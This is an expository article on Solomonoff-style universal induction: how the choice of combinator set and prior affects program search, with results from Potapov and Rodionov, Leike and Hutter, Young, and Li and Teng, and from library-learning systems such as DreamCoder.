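If a greedy search can finish each stage before starting the next, the search times add up instead of multiplying. Finding three ten-bit restoring programs takes about 3,000 trials when searching for them one at a time, but about a billion when searching for them together. Franz and colleagues proved that always taking the shortest such program loses little compression, but no algorithm can reliably identify the shortest one. Their computable algorithm, ALICE, therefore explores alternative sequences of stages. Its time bound is exponential in the total length from all the stages,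 so the guarantee is much weaker than a simple sum of search times. A related Python program, WILLIAM, has nevertheless compressed simple sequences, recognised geometric shapes and, as part of a larger agent, played tic-tac-toe.

### Learning only part of the shortcut

An exact R′ is impossible if R is itself a universal machine, because no program can always compute the shortest description. Potapov and Rodionov (2018), in *Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover as an example of partial specialization*, therefore tried to keep the search and specialise only one of its steps, crossover. They replaced ordinary crossover with a neural network that takes two candidate solutions and the parameters of the problem, which ordinary crossover does not use, and outputs a new candidate.

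They compared this method with random search, an ordinary genetic algorithm, and a network that maps the parameters straight to a solution. The last of these corresponds to complete specialisation, with no search left. Both networks had five hidden layers, shrinking from 500 neurons to 100. The genetic algorithms kept small populations, for example ten survivors producing twenty children, to emphasise the effect of crossover. The tasks involved numbers rather than programs:

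| Task | Direct network | Search with trained crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise a quadratic function of five variables | good but imperfect | faster and more precise than ordinary crossover |
| Solve five linear equations | poor, though better than random search | much faster than ordinary crossover, but slightly less precise in the end |
| Fit a logistic regression classifier to 20 points | 98.45% accuracy | no result given |

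On the last task, the direct network scored slightly higher than a standard software library's 98.37%, leaving little for a search to improve. With only one hidden layer, the direct network reached 93.35%. The results on linear equations best support partial specialisation, because the direct network could not learn the whole mapping but the trained crossover still found good solutions in a few rounds.

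In further tests, both networks did badly on problems outside the range of their training data. Finding the exact minimum of the quadratic function requires division, but the networks memorised examples and interpolated between them instead of learning to divide. A version that received one parent instead of two performed about equally well, so the gain did not come from crossover, which combines two solutions. The network had learned a useful way to improve a candidate using the problem's parameters.

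Potapov and Rodionov suspected that the training objective was partly to blame. It rewarded the network for getting as close as possible to the best solution in a single step, even though the search would apply the network over many generations. They suggested training the entire search as one recurrent network. *Deep Neural Crossover* (2024) instead used reinforcement learning to train a network that selects which parts to inherit from several parents, favouring choices likely to improve fitness.

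## What do the results say about priors and bias in general AI?

The combinator experiments were part of a larger plan for building general AI. In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) argued that a general AI should be able to learn any computable regularity but should start with a strong bias towards the regularities of our world. They wanted to connect theorists' universal models with engineers' cognitive architectures. One universal model, AIXI, is an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, but nobody could ever run such an agent in full. Cognitive architectures, which combine modules for perception, memory, planning and other abilities, can be run, but each module can learn only the kinds of pattern its designers allowed for. Potapov and colleagues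 thought that no combination of such modules would be universal.

Their proposal starts from a small universal core and adds the familiar abilities as priors and search heuristics. In perception, an image can exceed a million bits, so a direct search for a program that produces it would face more than 10^100,000 alternatives. Representations, the shared programs of the AGI-14 paper, make the search manageable. Planning reuses the results of earlier searches, and attention directs computing time to the most informative or valuable part of a scene. A theory of mind, a set of built-in assumptions about how other agents think, would make some models of their behaviour more probable without ruling any out. The core could in principle learn all this unaided, but besides faster computers it would need to collect the information by acting in the real world, and the researchers suspected that it might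 have to repeat the whole of evolution.

Potapov and colleagues applied the same reasoning to motivation. Suppose an agent's only goal is to survive, and its value function (the rule that scores outcomes) has two values, alive and dead. A single agent can't learn from this, because it has never been dead. Pain and pleasure are useful substitutes, but they sometimes mislead, as when staying alive requires enduring pain. They thought friendliness raises the same problem, in that nobody can precisely specify it in advance as a value function external to an unbiased intelligence. The AI would need strong biases from the start or a way to learn better values during its lifetime. The paper sets out a research programme but doesn't test either approach.

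A strong bias that excludes nothing is at least mathematically easy to build. Let b be any computable model of the world and P a universal prior, and mix them:

    P′(x) = 0.999 · b(x) + 0.001 · P(x)

P′ loses almost nothing if b is right, and even if b is wrong, it gives every string at least a thousandth of the probability that P does, so it loses at most ten bits in total, however long the data. As with the choice of machine, this loss matters only when there is little data. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a mixture of this kind is universal.

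### A better prior can make the search worse

The 2012 plan lists priors and search heuristics together, and in some systems they are almost the same thing. In a learner that Solomonoff proposed, based on Levin search, making a program more probable always makes it quicker to find.

Genetic programming has no such rule, as the results with Y show. On the long block, adding Y to SK01 shortened the endless program from 91 bits to 68, which multiplied its prior weight by about eight million. Yet the search converged on wrong programs like Y(S0011). The prior was partly responsible, because Y shortens those programs too. But raising the error penalty fixed the search without changing the language or any program's prior weight.

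The runs of growing length give a cleaner example. The program W(SIWS(B1))(WS(B0)) takes 54 bits in SKICBW01, and adding Y to the set raises this to 56. The results got worse, although two extra bits should hardly matter.

Solomonoff had expected algorithmic probability to protect genetic programming from settling too early. Algorithmic probability keeps many models, including ones that currently look inferior, and new theories often reuse parts of failed ones. The SKY01 population lost this diversity. One response is to change how the search proposes candidates without changing the prior, as Potapov and Rodionov did with their trained crossover.

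### Can theory choose the machine?

Solomonoff would probably have accepted the 2013 paper's conclusion that nobody can fix the best combinator set in advance, at least to the extent that the choice depends on the task. He pointed out that a system with prior knowledge built into its reference machine can still find any describable regularity, as long as the machine is universal. He compared such a system to a human infant, who is born prepared to breathe air and fight certain infections, then revises its expectations with experience.

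For an agent that acts, universality is a much weaker safeguard. Leike and Hutter showed this with what they call a dogmatic prior. They start with any computable policy, for example always doing nothing, and define an environment ν. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture ξ. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to zero forever. The new prior is

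    ξ′ = ½ ν + ½ ε ξ

where ε is small and rewards lie between 0 and 1. An obedient agent sees the same things under ν and ξ, so no observation ever counts against ν, and the agent's belief in it stays at 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that disobedience means zero reward forever, so disobeying is worth less than 0.01. It will obey for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. In a task that pays one point for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can hold the agent to a policy that gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing.

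A small translation constant between two machines doesn't protect against a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to emulate the ordinary one. In the other direction, the extra length depends largely on how complicated the policy is.

This result concerns a failure to explore. AIXI has unlimited computing power, but more data don't help because it never tries the actions that would correct its belief. Potapov and Rodionov's system only predicts, so it receives the next symbol whatever it predicted. The construction is still relevant to their remark about friendliness, because a prior alone can determine an ideal agent's behaviour while the reward scheme stays the same. This works only if someone can already write the desired behaviour down as a policy.

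Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines emulate each other. He looked for a stable distribution over the machines and found that none exists. Another approach is to require short translations to and from a standard machine, but that still leaves the standard machine to be chosen.

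Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, rejects the idea of a universal prior altogether, building on an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can construct a computable sequence that it never learns by choosing, at each step, a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Solomonoff's own predictor avoids this problem only because it is not computable, and no runnable approximation is guaranteed to learn every computable sequence. Advising researchers to approximate the ideal doesn't help much either, since any computable predictor counts as an approximation on some machine. Sterkenburg recommends thinking hard about which biases a learner has and where they are appropriate.

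The argument supports and extends the 2013 conclusion. The rule for choosing combinators is part of a system's program, so a system that chooses its own is also a computable predictor, and there is some sequence it fails to predict. But that sequence is constructed to make one particular learner fail, so its existence gives no reason to prefer SK01 or SKICBW01 for a string of 45 symbols.

### Starting with every machine

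If no single machine deserves trust, a learner could begin with all of them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives every universal machine U an initial weight H(U) and updates the weights on a dataset of separate strings:

    H(U | x₁, …, xₙ)  ∝  H(U) · P_U(x₁) · … · P_U(xₙ)

Machines that gave the earlier strings a high probability have more influence on the next prediction. A rough version with three combinator sets shows the effect. Suppose they start with equal weights, and estimate each probability from the shortest program given earlier for the string:

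| Set | 0101… | Long block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK01 | 39 bits | 67 bits | 106 bits |
| SKICBW01 | 29 bits | 79 bits | 108 bits |
| SKY01 | 12 bits | 68 bits | 80 bits |

After two strings, the odds favour SKY01 over SK01 by about 67 million to 1, but genetic programming's performance collapsed on the long block when it used SKY01. Young's rule scores machines on their priors without accounting for how hard their programs are to find.

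Young proves that these mixtures are the same class of priors as Solomonoff's. Every weighted mixture of universal machines matches ordinary algorithmic probability on some single machine, and vice versa. Updating the weights therefore amounts to replacing the reference machine. Solomonoff had proposed something similar for a series of problems, in which the learner solves the first problem on machine M, then changes M into a machine M′ that treats the second problem as M would have if given both problems. He noted that constructing M′ exactly is very time-consuming but that approximations are easy to find.

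The theorem also bounds the error. If the true source of the data starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000, the extra loss on the whole dataset is less than ten bits. Over a thousand strings, that averages less than 0.01 bits per string, but all of it could fall on the first few. The method still depends on the initial weights and is as incomputable as the original.

### When the choice matters little, and when it matters enormously

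Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that experience cannot justify a learner's first bias. Without one, any record of past problems is equally compatible with every possible next problem. They propose favouring programs that are short for someone who has access to all existing information. Their reference machine has a second input, q, which holds this background, for instance a snapshot of the web. A program that needs another language can fetch an interpreter from q instead of containing one. Their main theorem compares the resulting predictor with any rival program p on data x:

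    loss with q − loss of p  ≤  (information about x in p but not in q) + constant

A rival can win by a large margin only if it already contains information about the answer. The choice of machine then matters little, because anyone with a better machine can put a description of it in q.

Some dependence remains when there is little data. Writing Y with S and K takes twelve symbols, or 47 bits in SK01. If q contained a library of a thousand definitions, pointing to Y would take only about ten bits, but ten bits still change the odds on a prediction by a factor of about a thousand. Larger libraries also need longer addresses. Ebtekar and colleagues give the extreme case of Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book and is useless because directions to a book are as long as its text. They also assume unlimited time to search q, which sets aside the problem that Potapov and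 Rodionov's system faced.

Real learners only approximate the ideal predictor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much error this adds. Let η be the extra loss in bits, averaged over data drawn from the prior. The extra squared error, averaged over sources in the same way, is at most about 0.69η. For a single source with prior weight w, it can be as large as roughly η/w.

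Their proof uses predictions that hardly ever matter. Suppose the ideal predictor gives an opening string a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the next 100 predictions after it are replaced with coin flips. This adds at most 0.1 bits to the average loss, because the opening is so rare. But if the true source always begins with that string, the learner guesses blindly 100 times in a row.

This makes the differences between combinator sets look much more serious. As a rough illustration, suppose that the probability of an opening stretch of 0101… equals the weight of its shortest program. With η at a thousandth of a bit, the same trick allows about 550 million blind guesses in SK01 but only four in SKY01. The upper bounds on the ideal predictor's total squared error were 13.5 for SK01 and 4 for SKY01. Each extra bit of description adds a constant to the bound for an ideal learner, but it can double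 the number of blind guesses for an approximate one.

Li and Teng also consider a learner that trains with one machine's prior and is given problems drawn from another's. If description lengths on the two machines differ by at most c bits, the bound on the average extra error grows with c + 4^c · η. When c is 10, η is multiplied by about a million. When c is 617, the larger of Tromp's two translation overheads, the multiplier has 372 digits. The actual loss may be tiny, but the bound is too loose to be useful for machines that differ this much.

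Their remedy resembles the 2012 proposal. If a tenth of the training examples come from an important family of tasks, the approximation term for that family is on the order of 10η, however rare the family was before. The other tasks keep nine tenths of their weight, so the bias doesn't exclude any of them. The result assumes that training reaches a given η, and how hard that is depends on the search.

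### Learning new combinators

Potapov and Rodionov described choosing the combinator set as a higher level of search, and they left its automation open. Their published programs already suggest a candidate. In SK01, the endless programs for 000…, 0101… and 0111… all begin with SSS(SSS). Suppose a learner names this expression E and adds it to the set:

| String | Program in SK01 | Bits | Program with E | Bits |
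|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000… | SSS(SSS)(S(K0)) | 35 | E(S(K0)) | 16 |
| 0101… | SSS(SSS)(S(K(01))) | 39 | E(S(K(01))) | 21 |
| 0111… | SSS(SSS)(S(K(0111))) | 47 | E(S(K(0111))) | 29 |

Including the 23 bits needed to define E, the total falls from 121 bits to 89. With only the first string, the total would rise from 35 bits to 39, so the learner should not add E. Adding E also makes programs that don't use it slightly longer, because there are five symbols to choose from. The SK01 solution for the long block would grow from 67 bits to about 72.

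Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, derives a similar threshold for concepts that are directions in a vector space. A new direction is worth adding only if it reduces error by more than the fixed penalty for another dimension, and a learner can compute the best direction directly with linear algebra. With programs, however, a learner has to find solutions before it can compare them, and equivalent solutions may look different, as 0111 and W011 did in the 2013 experiments.

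In *Bootstrap Learning via Modular Concept Discovery*, published in the same year as those experiments, Dechter, Malmaud, Adams and Tenenbaum automated this kind of learning. Their system, which also builds programs from combinators, searches for solutions to a set of problems, compresses the successful programs by extracting shared parts, then searches again using those parts. On algebraic formula and Boolean circuit tasks, it solved almost none of the problems in the first round but many after several rounds. It improved partly because the extracted parts made solutions shorter. If new symbols for these parts halve the length of a 20-bit solution, an exhaustive search has to check about a thousand candidates instead of a million.

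DreamCoder (Ellis et al., 2021) added a neural network that learns which parts of the library to try on a given problem. It thus learns both a prior (the library) and a search bias (the network), and it solved more new problems with both than with either alone.

A learned library may also go unused. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) examined LEGO-Prover, which uses a language model and stores proved lemmas for use in later mathematical proofs. They found no evidence that it directly reused the lemmas it had learned, and its advantage over prompting the model alone disappeared once they accounted for the computation used. Combinators could be checked the same way, by counting how often later solutions contain the new symbol and then repeating the search without it, with the same number of candidates.
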